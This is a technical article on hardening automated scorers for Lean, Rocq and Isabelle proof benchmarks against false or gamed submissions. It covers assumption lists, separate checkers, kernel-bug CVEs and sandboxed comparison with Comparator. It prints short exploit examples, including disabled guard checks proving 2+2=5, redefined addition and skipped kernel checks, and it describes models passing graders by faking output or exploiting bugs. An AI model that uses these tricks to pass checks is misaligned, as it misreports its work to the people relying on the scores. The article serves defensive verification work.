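A filter on the submitted text misses a `sorry` in the scorer's header. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that benchmark developers often state an unsolved theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then makes the theorem available to everything that follows, so a submission that contains no banned word can cite it as if someone had proved it. The paper recommends the keyword `proof_wanted`, which lets Lean check the statement without making it available for later use.

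The main drawback for the model is that it cannot freely introduce definitions and lemmas. It can put short lemmas inside the proof, as *s2n-bignum-bench* allows, but it cannot define a new data type there. *Vero* requires programs as well as proofs, so it gives agents a full repository with marked slots. The grader copies only the contents of the slots into a fresh version of the repository, which discards any changes to the specifications or other fixed code.

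*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that lets the model edit only the proof and checks at every step that the statement is unchanged, but does not ban `unsafe` or programs that run inside the proof. The model may even use `sorry` and `native_decide` while it explores, because `sorry` shows which goals remain and native evaluation can indicate whether a claim is true. A list of banned words applied at every step would prevent this. The system restricts only the final proof and relies on SafeVerify to enforce those restrictions.

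## The view that the assistant's own list of assumptions is enough

All three assistants have a command that lists what a finished theorem depends on, so a scorer can check that list instead of searching the source text for words that weaken a check. The list covers every lemma the proof uses, including lemmas from other files. A switch affects the list in the same way whether the author wrote it openly, a macro generated it, or it came from a build file. The scorer then only has to compare the list with the assumptions it permits.

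Relying on the assistant's list also avoids many false alarms. The list does not change if a comment mentions an axiom, or if an abandoned helper lemma ends in `sorry` and the theorem does not use it. The approach has also worked on ordinary failures, such as the unfinished lemma in the Lean project on MIP\* = RE.

### Print Assumptions in Rocq

Suppose a submission called `Submission.v` proves a false theorem with the looping function from the section on Rocq:

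```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint f (n : nat) : False := f n.
Set Guard Checking.

Theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5.
Proof. destruct (f 0). Qed.
```

The file compiles, and the guard check is on again by the time Rocq reaches the theorem. The scorer then compiles a file of its own:

```
Require Submission.
Print Assumptions Submission.target.
```

Rocq prints a list with one entry:

```
Axioms:
Submission.f is assumed to be guarded.
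```

Coq's *assumptions.ml*, the source code of the command in version 8.16.1, shows how Rocq arrives at this answer:

1. It looks up the theorem's proof, even if the proof ends in `Qed` and later definitions cannot unfold it.
2. It does the same for every constant and data type that the proof mentions, then for everything those mention, and so on. It keeps track of what it has visited, so it examines each item only once.
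3. It reads the typing flags saved with each item. Every flag that was off produces an entry in the list, and so does every constant without a body.

The entries look like this:

| What the file did | Entry in the list |
|---|---|
| Defined `f` with the guard check off | `f is assumed to be guarded.` |
| Defined `bad` with the positivity check off | `bad is assumed to be positive.` |
| Defined `g` with the universe check off | `g relies on an unsafe hierarchy.` |
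| Declared an axiom or used `Admitted` | The name and its statement, such as `shortcut : False` |

A constant without a body is usually an axiom or an admitted lemma, but it can also be a theorem whose proof Rocq skipped during compilation. The 8.16.1 code lists such a theorem as an axiom, which gives some protection if a scorer is misconfigured to skip proofs.

A module can hide the body of a definition behind an interface that shows only its type. The command has to look inside the module, or it would report the definition as an axiom. A 2018 Coq issue, *Print Assumptions spuriously reports axioms from module types defined in another file*, describes a related fault. Such an error makes a scorer reject a sound proof, which is less harmful than accepting a false one.

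Rocq's output is acceptable only if it is "Closed under the global context" or every entry is an axiom on the scorer's list. The scorer should compare each axiom's statement as well as its name, because a submission can declare an axiom with a familiar name and a different statement. According to the Rocq Prover manual, the flag `Printing Fully Qualified` has made Rocq print complete names since version 9.2, which removes some of the ambiguity.

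Rejecting every assumption that isn't on an approved list is safer than searching the output for suspicious phrases, because the wording can differ between programs. For example, coq-serapi, an interface that lets other programs communicate with Coq, has its own code for printing the assumptions. Its source code shows that it prints "is positive" for a function defined with the guard check off, so a scorer that searched for "guarded" would miss this entry.

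Older versions also examine less, and in the 8.16.1 code the search follows a theorem's proof but not its statement. The proof usually mentions the functions in the statement anyway, but if a benchmark asks for a program as well as a theorem, the scorer should query the program separately. Since 9.2, one command can take several names.

Before 9.2, the command also did not check the statements of axioms, so it could miss assumptions used by the definitions in those statements. This matters little for scoring, because an unfamiliar axiom is already a reason to reject the proof.

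### thm_oracles and has_skip_proof in Isabelle

In Isabelle, a theorem carries the names of the oracles it depends on, so the command does not need a stored proof. Suppose a theory called `Submission` turns on `quick_and_dirty` and proves `target` with `sorry`. The scorer can build this theory on top of it:

```
theory Check
  imports Submission
begin

thm_oracles Submission.target

ML ‹
  if Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof @{thms Submission.target}
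  then error "target depends on skip_proof" else ()
›

end
```

The output of `thm_oracles` has roughly this form:

```
oracles:
  skip_proof
```

The command only prints the names, and the build succeeds whatever they are. The ML lines use the true-or-false result of `Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof` to make the build fail, so a scorer can rely on the exit status instead of reading the output.

`has_skip_proof` checks for only one oracle, so it returns false for a theorem that depends on native evaluation or on an oracle that the submission declared itself. The acceptance rule should therefore require that `thm_oracles` list no oracles except those the scorer's owner trusts. The ML function `Thm_Deps.all_oracles` returns the whole list, so the same theory can enforce this rule.

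Axioms are not oracles in Isabelle, so a theorem proved from an added axiom passes both checks. The scorer needs a separate test for added axioms, which is harder in Isabelle than in Rocq or Lean because Isabelle also stores ordinary definitions as axioms once it has checked their form. A list of all the axioms in a theory is therefore long, and most of the axioms in it are harmless.

### #print axioms in Lean

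The Lean command is `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name. It goes through the theorem and everything the theorem depends on, and collects the axioms it finds. In Lean, the name of a file is not part of a theorem's name, so the scorer's file can be as short as this:

```
import Submission
#print axioms target
```

If the proof contains a `sorry` and uses no other axiom, Lean prints:

```
'target' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
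```

Native evaluation also leaves axioms in the list, under names that depend on the Lean version. The same rule applies in all these cases. According to the Lean Language Reference, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. An empty list is also fine, and Lean then prints that the theorem "does not depend on any axioms".

In Lean, the list is not enough by itself even for the documented switches, because `debug.skipKernelTC` adds no axiom and the command therefore shows nothing unusual for an unchecked proof. The manual's order of recommended checks supports this conclusion, since it lists code that adds "unchecked theorems" among the things that `lean4checker` catches, at the step after the axiom list. The manual gives no sample output for `debug.skipKernelTC`, but a scorer's owner can confirm the result on the installed version with a short test file.

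### Running the query outside the submission

The query belongs in the scorer's own file, because if the submission contains it, the scorer cannot tell whether the query produced the output. All three assistants let a file print arbitrary text, so a submission could print "Closed under the global context" without running `Print Assumptions`. This need not be deliberate deception, since a model might copy the expected output from a training example.

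Adding the query to the end of the submitted text is only slightly better. Lean's `#exit` command makes the system ignore the rest of the file, so if the submission contains it, the query never runs. A scorer that rejects a file only when the output lists a forbidden axiom will then accept the submission. The scorer should treat missing output as a failure.

The lines before the query can also change its meaning. A file might open a module or namespace and define a second theorem called `target` in it. The short name can then refer to that one, which may be sound but irrelevant. In a separate file, the scorer can query the intended theorem by its full name, such as `Submission.target` in Rocq.

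A separate file does not remove the submission's influence entirely. The effects differ between the assistants:

- In Rocq, `Require` without `Import` leaves out a file's short names and notations, as Coq's manual explains. It still applies settings that the submission marked as `global`, and it loads any plugins the submission uses.
- In Isabelle, a theory inherits ML definitions from the theories it imports. A submission could define another `Thm_Deps` of its own, and the scorer's ML lines might then call the wrong function.
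- In Lean, importing a file also imports its additions to the language. These could in principle change what `#print axioms` does.

These possibilities hardly matter for a file that merely used a switch. A scorer can exclude them by collecting the assumptions in its own program, which reads the stored declarations as data. In Rocq, the function behind `Print Assumptions` is available to OCaml programs. According to its version 9.3 documentation, Rocq Prover's *Assumptions*, the function takes a list of names and returns the assumptions with their types. A program that calls it can compare names and types directly instead of interpreting printed text.

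The command may be slow on a large library. According to a comment in the 8.16.1 source, retrieving the body of a definition "can be very costly", and a proof may depend on thousands of definitions. A scorer should put a time limit on the query as well as on compilation.

### A universe check that stayed off

So far, `Print Assumptions` has reported every Rocq switch. The main counterexample became public on 24 August 2026 as CVE-2026-72714, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck describes the fault in its advisory, *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*. The advisory credits Jonathan Brossard of MOABI and Gaëtan Gilbert, a release manager of Rocq 9.1.

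The fault arises because Rocq keeps the setting for the universe check both in the typing flag it saves with each declaration and in the universe graph, the data structure where the kernel stores the conditions on universe levels. According to Rocq Prover's *Module UGraph*, part of the kernel's code documentation, when the graph's setting turns the check off, adding a contradictory condition does not cause an error, and tests such as whether one level is at most another always succeed.

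According to VulnCheck, the following happens in the affected versions when a module turns off the universe check with the prefix `Local`:

1. Inside the module, both settings are off.
2. When the module closes, Rocq turns the typing flag back on but leaves the graph's setting off.
3. The command `Test Universe Checking`, which displays the current setting, reports that the check is on.
4. The kernel nevertheless continues to accept definitions with contradictory universe levels. Hurkens's paradox then gives a proof of `False`.
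5. `Print Assumptions` reports that the proof is "Closed under the global context".

The last step matches the 8.16.1 source code, in which the command reports a universe problem only if the flag saved with a declaration is off. Rocq had already turned the flag back on. The proof of `False` comes after the module and needs no axiom, plugin or unsafe feature of its own. A scorer that relied on this list would therefore accept a proof of any statement.

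VulnCheck lists all versions through 9.2.0 as affected and does not say when the fault began. The command for turning off the universe check first appeared in version 8.11, so older versions are presumably safe from this problem.

NVD's *CVE-2026-72714 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows VulnCheck's severity score of 6.8 out of 10 (medium). NVD has not added its own assessment. The score assumes that an attacker has to get someone to process a prepared file. An automated scorer processes every file it receives, so this condition gives it little protection.

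The advisory does not specify whether `rocqchk`, Rocq's separate checker, detects the problem, but there is some reason to expect that it does. According to Rocq's source code, the checker examines each constant under the flags saved with it. If those flags show that the universe check was on, the checker should repeat the check, and it runs in a new process without the faulty setting. This is an inference from the code, so a scorer's owner should test it before relying on it.

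It is also uncertain whether a fix exists. According to VulnCheck's advisory, none is available. On 24 July, a month before the advisory, gares (2026) announced a release candidate for version 9.3 and expected the final version about a month later. *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, the tracker entry that Vasilev (2026) opened for the Linux distribution Fedora, now lists Rocq 9.3.0 packages as the fixed version. Fedora closed the entry on 6 October.

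Fedora's entry is weaker evidence than it appears. The update that closed it contained more than 200 packages, and Fedora closed another of Vasilev's entries at the same moment with the same version number. The second entry concerns a guard-check fault, apparently one that VulnCheck says version 9.2.0 had already fixed. The version number on Fedora's entries may therefore show only that Fedora had moved to Rocq 9.3.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a commercial vulnerability tracker, still listed no fixed version on 21 November.

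OffSeq also records that code demonstrating the fault is public, though it has no evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. The entry links to Rocq's report of the problem, issue 22287. Users of version 9.3.0 can look for that number in Rocq's release notes or list of changes.

Until a fix is confirmed, a text filter for `Universe Checking` gives some protection, since the submission has to turn off the check once. As with other filters, someone could write a file that gets around it.

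### Settings that disappear in functors

Two other gaps concern functors, Rocq's modules that take other modules as parameters. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains one of them. A functor can mark a parameter as `Inline`. When someone applies such a functor, Rocq copies the body of the supplied definition into the result instead of referring to the definition by name.

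If the universe check was off for the original definition, the copy does not record this. The new constant does not refer to the original, so `Print Assumptions` never reaches the record of the missing check. Someone can prove `False` in the original definition, pass it through the functor and obtain a theorem whose list of assumptions does not show that the check was off.

According to the version 8.20.0 copy of Coq's list of critical bugs, this gap has existed since version 8.6, and Jason Gross found it. The copy also lists a similar gap, found by Gilbert and present since at least version 8.11, in which the universe check is off when someone applies a functor. It lists both as unfixed, and VulnCheck still counts version 9.2.0 as affected by the gap with inlined parameters.

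The developers say that the separate checker, `coqchk` (now called `rocqchk`), rejects the compiled files in both cases, and they rate the risk as "moderate if not using coqchk, none if using coqchk". There is no such clear answer about the checker for CVE-2026-72714.

A generated proof is unlikely to run into these gaps by accident. Most benchmark proofs don't need to define a functor, let alone one with an inlined parameter and a disabled check. But a model can learn about the gaps from public descriptions, and training may reward it for any file that passes.

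### Whether the list belongs to the trusted code

Judging by their risk rating, the Rocq developers do not expect `Print Assumptions` to be the final safeguard. Jason Rute argues more generally that such reports come from interface code, which is not part of the kernel. A scorer that relies on the assumption report therefore depends on that code as well as the kernel.

The organisation of Rocq's source code supports Rute's description, since `assumptions.ml` belongs to the part of the system that implements commands, separate from the kernel. The gap with inlined parameters is also a good example of the problem, because the user had openly turned off the check and Rocq then lost track of this.

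CVE-2026-72714 fits the argument less well. The faulty setting was in the universe graph, which is part of the kernel, and the kernel accepted definitions it should have rejected. Even a perfectly written assumptions report would have missed the fault, because the saved flag was wrong. The remedy has to be a corrected kernel or a second check of the proof.

Lean's developers also regard the axiom list as an intermediate step. Their manual describes four levels of checking, and `#print axioms` is the second. It protects against incomplete proofs, explicit uses of `sorry` and custom axioms, provided that the imported libraries were written honestly. When the scorer queries a submission from another file, the submission is itself an imported library, so this condition applies to it too.

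There is less agreement about Isabelle. Makarius, its main developer, has disagreed with Haslbeck and Wimmer about the record of oracles, so a scorer's owner has no clear assurance from him that the record is suitable for this purpose.

The list is still necessary. `rocqchk` applies the flags saved with each declaration, so it does not repeat the guard check on the function `f` in the example at the start of this section. A scorer that skipped `Print Assumptions` and checked only that `rocqchk` finished without an error could accept the proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

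## The view that a separate program must check the compiled proof again

`Print Assumptions`, `thm_oracles` and `#print axioms` run in a session that has loaded the submission, so the submission's code can affect their output. A separate checker runs in a new process after the build, where it reads the stored proof and type-checks it without running any of the submission's code.

A Lean bug from July 2026 shows the benefit. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), release notes from the non-profit that develops Lean, credits Patrick Hulin, helped by the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding it. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect users who exported the proof and checked it in another process, as Lean's manual recommends for untrusted files.

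The second check can also use different source code. `lean4checker` runs Lean's own kernel again, so it repeats any mistake in that kernel. Nanoda is a Lean checker that another developer wrote separately, so it can catch some of those mistakes.

### What rocqchk checks

Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, reads compiled `.vo` files:

```
rocqchk -o Submission.vo
```

According to the Rocq Prover manual, the command loads the named library and everything it depends on, and type-checks all of it. The exit status is normal if the command finds no errors and positive if it finds any. The manual says the error messages are not meant to explain what is wrong. This hardly matters to a scorer that only needs pass or fail.

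The checker covers the logical content of a file, which means each name with its type and body. It does not check notations, implicit arguments or the link between short and full names.

Checking the standard library again for every submission is slow. With the option `-admit`, `rocqchk` verifies only a checksum when it loads a library and does not type-check the library or its dependencies. With `-norec`, it checks a single module but not its dependencies. The manual warns that if a library is checked once and admitted in later runs, someone could replace the file in between. A scorer can avoid this by keeping its libraries where submissions cannot overwrite them.

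### Why rocqchk accepts the switches

The manual recommends `rocqchk` for making sure that a third-party library has not been forged and cannot introduce inconsistencies. This is too optimistic for a file that has turned off a check. In version 9.2, a function in the Rocq Development Team's *checkFlags.ml* chooses the typing flags for each declaration. It takes the guard, positivity, universe and definitional UIP settings from the saved declaration. Other settings, such as whether `Set` is impredicative and whether the checker may use compiled code, come from the checker's own run.

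For the looping function `f` from the previous section, this works as follows:

1. The checker reads in the saved record of `f` that the guard check was off.
2. It turns off its own guard check and type-checks the body of `f`, which has the right type.
3. It turns to the theorem `target`, whose record shows all checks on. The proof uses `f 0` as a proof of `False`, and this has the right type too.
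4. It finds no error and ends with the normal exit status, although the theorem states that 2 + 2 = 5.

This behaviour is intentional and dates from the 2019 change that introduced the commands. Three days after SimonBoulier proposed the change, the reviewer SkySkimmer reported that Coq's test suite was failing because the checker ignored the flags saved with each declaration. SimonBoulier then made the checker use those flags. At first the checker also copied the settings for compiled code and tried to use native compilation, which made another test fail. SkySkimmer objected that the checker should not use compiled code at all, and version 9.2 still keeps those settings separate.

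The failing tests are good evidence for what the source code suggests. The checker evidently rejected test files that turned off a check, and the developers treated the rejections as a fault in the checker. A scorer's owner can confirm the current behaviour by running `rocqchk` on the looping function.

Skipping the checks that a file disabled makes sense for developers who use the switches openly. If the checker repeated every check, it would reject any library that defines the Ackermann function with the guard check off, even though the function terminates. Because it skips some, a scorer cannot rely on its exit status alone.

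### The context summary

The option `-o` makes `rocqchk` print a summary of what the loaded libraries assume. Coq Development Team's *check_stat.ml*, from version 8.20, prints six entries:

| Entry | What a scorer should normally require |
|---|---|
| Whether `Set` is predicative or impredicative | Predicative |
| Whether rewrite rules are allowed | Not allowed |
| Axioms | Only names on the scorer's list |
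| Constants/Inductives relying on type-in-type | `<none>` |
| Constants/Inductives relying on unsafe (co)fixpoints | `<none>` |
| Inductives whose positivity is assumed | `<none>` |

The last three entries correspond to the universe, guard and positivity checks. For the looping function, the summary should contain these lines:

```
* Constants/Inductives relying on unsafe (co)fixpoints:
    Submission.f
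```

`Print Assumptions` follows the dependencies of one theorem, whereas the `rocqchk -o` summary covers every declaration in every loaded library. An axiom declared in a library the submission imports therefore appears in the summary even if the theorem doesn't use it. To avoid rejecting submissions because of such axioms, a scorer can run `rocqchk -o` once on the permitted libraries and then look only for additional entries in each submission's summary.

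The wider coverage also helps when a functor copies a definition. `Print Assumptions` can miss a setting in that case, but the summary should still list the original definition if it is in a loaded file.

The summary lists axioms only by name, so a scorer still needs `Print Assumptions` to see their statements. It also omits definitional UIP, although the checker takes that setting from the file. This omission is less serious, since the only known problem with the setting is that type-checking may not finish.

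`rocqchk` is also limited because it is not fully independent of the kernel. Both source files use the kernel's own modules for declarations and environments, so the two programs share at least some code, and a bug in that code could make both accept the same false proof. For example, if the checker uses the kernel's guard check, it also needs the repairs from version 9.1.

### What lean4checker catches

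The result for Lean is the opposite, because Lean does not save the setting that skipped the kernel. Suppose a submission sets `debug.skipKernelTC`, and its own tactic offers a proof of `True` as the proof of `2 + 2 = 5`. The build succeeds, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. `lean4checker` then works as follows:

1. It starts a new process and reads the declarations from the `.olean` file, including the wrong proof term.
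2. It passes each declaration to Lean's kernel again. The submission had set the option only for its own session, so the kernel now runs its type check.
3. The kernel works out that the term proves `True`, which does not match the statement, and reports an error.

According to The Lean Language Reference, replaying the declarations can also reveal accidental faults, such as bugs in how Lean tracks the kernel's state while it processes proofs in parallel or imports files.

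The manual recommends building the project and then running `lean4checker --fresh` on the module with the theorem. Without `--fresh`, the user can select which modules to check and accept the rest unchecked, which saves time when a submission imports Mathlib. This seems safe if the scorer supplies its own copy of Mathlib and checks every submitted module. Checking only the module with the main theorem would miss a false lemma in a submitted helper file.

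`lean4checker` does not replace the axiom list. An axiom is a valid declaration without a proof, so the kernel accepts axioms, including `sorryAx`, again on replay. The tool also cannot verify native evaluation. Up to Lean 4.28, it had no access to the compiler, and since 4.29 it has only axioms to check in place of the computations.

The tool also assumes that `.olean` files have a valid structure, and the manual warns that an attacker could craft one with invalid pointers or strings. An attacker might not need to do this, because Lean runs a submission's code during the build. If that code has taken over the machine, it can replace the checker, so starting a new process on the same machine no longer helps. The manual still recommends running `lean4checker` routinely to protect against bugs and deter simple attacks.

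### Nanoda and other independent kernels

*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, points out that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never considered, so the developer's tests are unlikely to catch them. Someone who writes a second kernel has to work through the same cases and may handle them differently. If the two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

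Rechecking a proof works best if the second checker is not copied from the first kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that Carneiro's kernel derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

Nanoda, a checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, parses and checks declarations that another program has exported to a text format. It doesn't read `.olean` files, so it avoids the problem of invalid pointers. The owner of a scorer can also configure which axioms nanoda permits.

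The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many kernels on the same tests. Anyone can write and submit a kernel, according to Lean FRO (2026). Each test is an exported set of declarations, and most have a correct answer, either accept or reject. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* explains that the remaining tests, where a kernel may do either, do not count towards the scores for soundness and completeness.

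The tests range from a single definition to the whole of Mathlib. Two of them try to derive `False` from an unsafe definition and from a partial one, and both the official kernel and nanoda reject them. The figures in this table come from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*:

| Kernel | Invalid tests rejected | Valid tests accepted | Time for Mathlib | Memory for Mathlib |
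|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, version 4.35.0 | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| Nanoda | 97 of 97 | 148 of 150 | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |

The two valid tests that nanoda did not accept are `level-index-out-of-order` and `sparse-name-index`. They appear to concern unusual numbering in the export file, so ordinary proofs are unlikely to run into the problem. The Arena cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so some of the 97 may be crashes. A scorer would fail the submission in either case.

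The times are calculated from processor instruction counts, at a fixed rate of six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. They do not show how much time a user saves by running several threads at once. Bailey said nanoda was so much faster because it has only one task and can therefore use simpler data structures.

Checking with a second kernel is thus practical even for large proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists at least nine kernels besides the official one that accept mathlib. These results may still change, because the Arena has not yet closed its first round, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*.

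A perfect score is weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem, because some of the tests come from known bugs and developers can repair their kernels until they pass. The score provides little information about bugs that nobody has reported.

The most useful evidence for independent kernels comes from kernel bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a case in which several versions of the official kernel accepted a faulty data type and accepted it again on replay, while kernels that independently built the relevant rules rejected it.

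Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists a larger group of repairs to the official kernel. The notes describe five as fixes for soundness bugs and report that three of these bugs did not affect people who exported their proofs and checked them outside the build. The other two did, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In this small sample, rechecking with the same kernel in a new process stopped just over half of the bugs.

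### The Collatz case

One of those two bugs became widely known through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

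*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The one in Lean's kernel concerned nested data types, which refer to themselves through another type, as a tree does when its branches form a list. In some of these definitions, the kernel did not type-check one of the arguments, and an ill-typed argument could lead to a proof of `False`.

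Nanoda did check that argument, but it had a gap in how it checked expressions that extract a field from a structure. The disproof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, placed in the argument that Lean's kernel did not check.

To trigger the Lean bug, a file had to contain a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel. An ordinary definition could not trigger it, because the elaborator checks the argument first. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, the exploit worked without `sorry`, `debug.skipKernelTC` or a modified `.olean` file, and the resulting proof of `False` had no axioms. Listing the axioms would therefore not have revealed the problem. Replaying the proof through the same kernel did not help either, since Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that the bug also affected proofs checked outside the build.

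On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the Lean report, so users with an up-to-date nanoda were protected before Lean's developers knew about the problem. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for data types is a port of the official code.

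De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. This is a fair reading, though the case also weakens the usual argument for independent kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The bugs in the Collatz case were different, but a single proof could exploit both because a person or a model had combined them.

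It is unclear how this happened. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. The difference matters to a scorer because updating promptly would mostly solve the problem if the model learned of the bug from a public report. If models can find such bugs themselves, a training run could reward a false proof before anyone has reported the bug it uses.

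Lean's developers responded by promising to invest in testing and in more independent kernels, and version 4.33.0 added further checks to the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena now includes *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which requires a kernel to check the argument that Lean's official kernel had failed to check.

Independent kernels have since checked a far more prominent proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, expressed confidence in the proof after running independent checkers on it. They also examined whether the code stated the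 hypothesis correctly, which a kernel cannot determine.

### Rechecking Isabelle proofs

Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, also responded to the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. The title refers to the fact that Lean's kernel has its own rules for nested data types, whereas Isabelle/HOL leaves them to a package outside the kernel.

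Finished proofs are harder to recheck in Isabelle because it does not keep them by default.

The simplest check is to rebuild the theory from its source using the owner's `ROOT` file and the build option `-f`, with `skip_proofs` and `quick_and_dirty` turned off. This repeats every inference and takes about as long as the original build. It also reruns any ML code in the submission in the same process as the kernel, so it protects against an old result or a bad setting, but not against code that interferes with the session.

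Isabelle can instead record complete proofs, with `record_proofs` set to 2, and export them for another program to check. The recorded proof contains every inference, including the many small steps that automatic methods take, so the build needs much more time and memory. Checking a theorem completely also requires the proofs of the library theorems it depends on, so the owner has to build those libraries with recording on.

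In 2021, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf presented a checker for Isabelle's recorded proofs. They described Isabelle's underlying logic and its recorded proofs in Isabelle/HOL, wrote a program that checks the proofs, and proved that it accepts only what the logic permits. This correctness proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing can, although Isabelle itself checked it. They also ran the program on the proofs in a range of existing theories. They call the program inefficient, which makes it a poor fit for a training run that has to score thousands of files.

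Even with a recorded proof, scorers need to look for oracles and axioms. Where the author wrote `sorry`, the proof has no inference to check, so the checker can only reject the step or take it as given. Most scorers for Isabelle will probably have to settle for rebuilding submissions, and ban ML code in them because the rebuild would run it.

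## The view that the proof must be matched to a trusted statement in a sandbox

A submission can use no switch, add no axiom and pass a second check by the kernel, and still prove something other than what the benchmark asked for. This Lean file is an example:

```
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => 5⟩

theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The first line redefines addition of natural numbers so that every sum is 5. The theorem is true under that definition, so the kernel is right to accept it, even though its text is identical to that of a false statement. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the same method can produce a theorem that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is unrelated to it.

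A submission can also interfere with the machine that checks it. Lean runs code from the submitted file during the build, and an AI agent often has command-line access too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, warns that an agent could modify its own copy of Mathlib, the Lean installation or the file containing the statement.

On this view, the scorer has to keep its own copy of the statement, build the submission in a sandbox and compare the result with that copy. A sandbox limits what a program can do, such as which files it can change. For Lean, the main tool of this kind is Comparator, and The Lean Language Reference calls using it with external checkers the "gold standard".

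### Comparator's configuration file

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO. According to its documentation, Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the tool was meant for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems on the website Kaggle. Lean's timeline gives June 2026 as the launch date, but a public version existed in November 2025.

The scorer's owner writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The submission is the solution file, which states the theorem again and proves it. A configuration for a theorem called `target` looks like this:

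```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["target"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `challenge_module` | The Lean file with the trusted statement |
| `solution_module` | The Lean file with the submitted proof |
| `theorem_names` | The theorems that Comparator compares and checks |
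| `permitted_axioms` | The only axioms their proofs may use |
| `enable_nanoda` | Whether nanoda checks the proof as well as Lean's kernel |
| `definition_names` (optional) | Definitions that the challenge leaves for the solution to fill in |

The last field is for tasks that require a number, a program or some other object as well as a proof. For example, the challenge can leave `large : Nat` open and require a proof that `large` is greater than 37. Comparator then accepts any natural number for which the proof works.

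The documentation says that when a challenge leaves a definition open, someone, possibly a human, must always inspect the solution. Suppose the challenge leaves a proposition `answer` open and asks for a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a submission can define `answer` as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

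### How Comparator checks a submission

Comparator works through six steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read all files but can write only to the project's build directory and to `/dev`, where Linux keeps its devices.
2. It runs `lean4export`, a program that writes the compiled declarations out as text. This also happens in a sandbox, now without permission to write to the build directory.
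3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the statements. Each listed theorem must have the same statement in both exports, and every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly, must be the same too. Comparator always includes the built-in definitions that Lean's kernel treats specially.
5. It collects the axioms that the solution's theorems use, and rejects the submission if any of them is not on the permitted list.
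6. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel, and to nanoda if the owner has enabled it.

The submission's code runs only during the build in step 3. The export also protects the later steps from a crafted `.olean` file, because only the sandboxed exporter reads that file and Comparator receives text.

The file at the start of this section fails at step 4. Its theorem has the same text as the challenge, but in the export the challenge refers to Lean's own addition, while the theorem refers to the addition defined in the submission.

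### A submission with the kernel switched off

Suppose the challenge contains the false statement `theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry`, and a model submits this:

```
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true in
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  wrong_term
```

Here `wrong_term` is a tactic like the one in the `lean4checker` example, which offers a proof of `True` whatever the goal is. The submission defines it earlier in the file. Comparator handles the submission as follows:

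- The build succeeds, so a compile-only scorer would accept the file at this point.
- The export contains the name `target`, its statement and the wrong proof term, but not the option.
- The comparison succeeds. Both files have a theorem called `target`, with the same statement and the same definition of addition.
- The axiom check succeeds too, because a proof of `True` needs no axioms.
- Lean's kernel then works out that the term proves `True`, not `2 + 2 = 5`, and Comparator rejects the submission.

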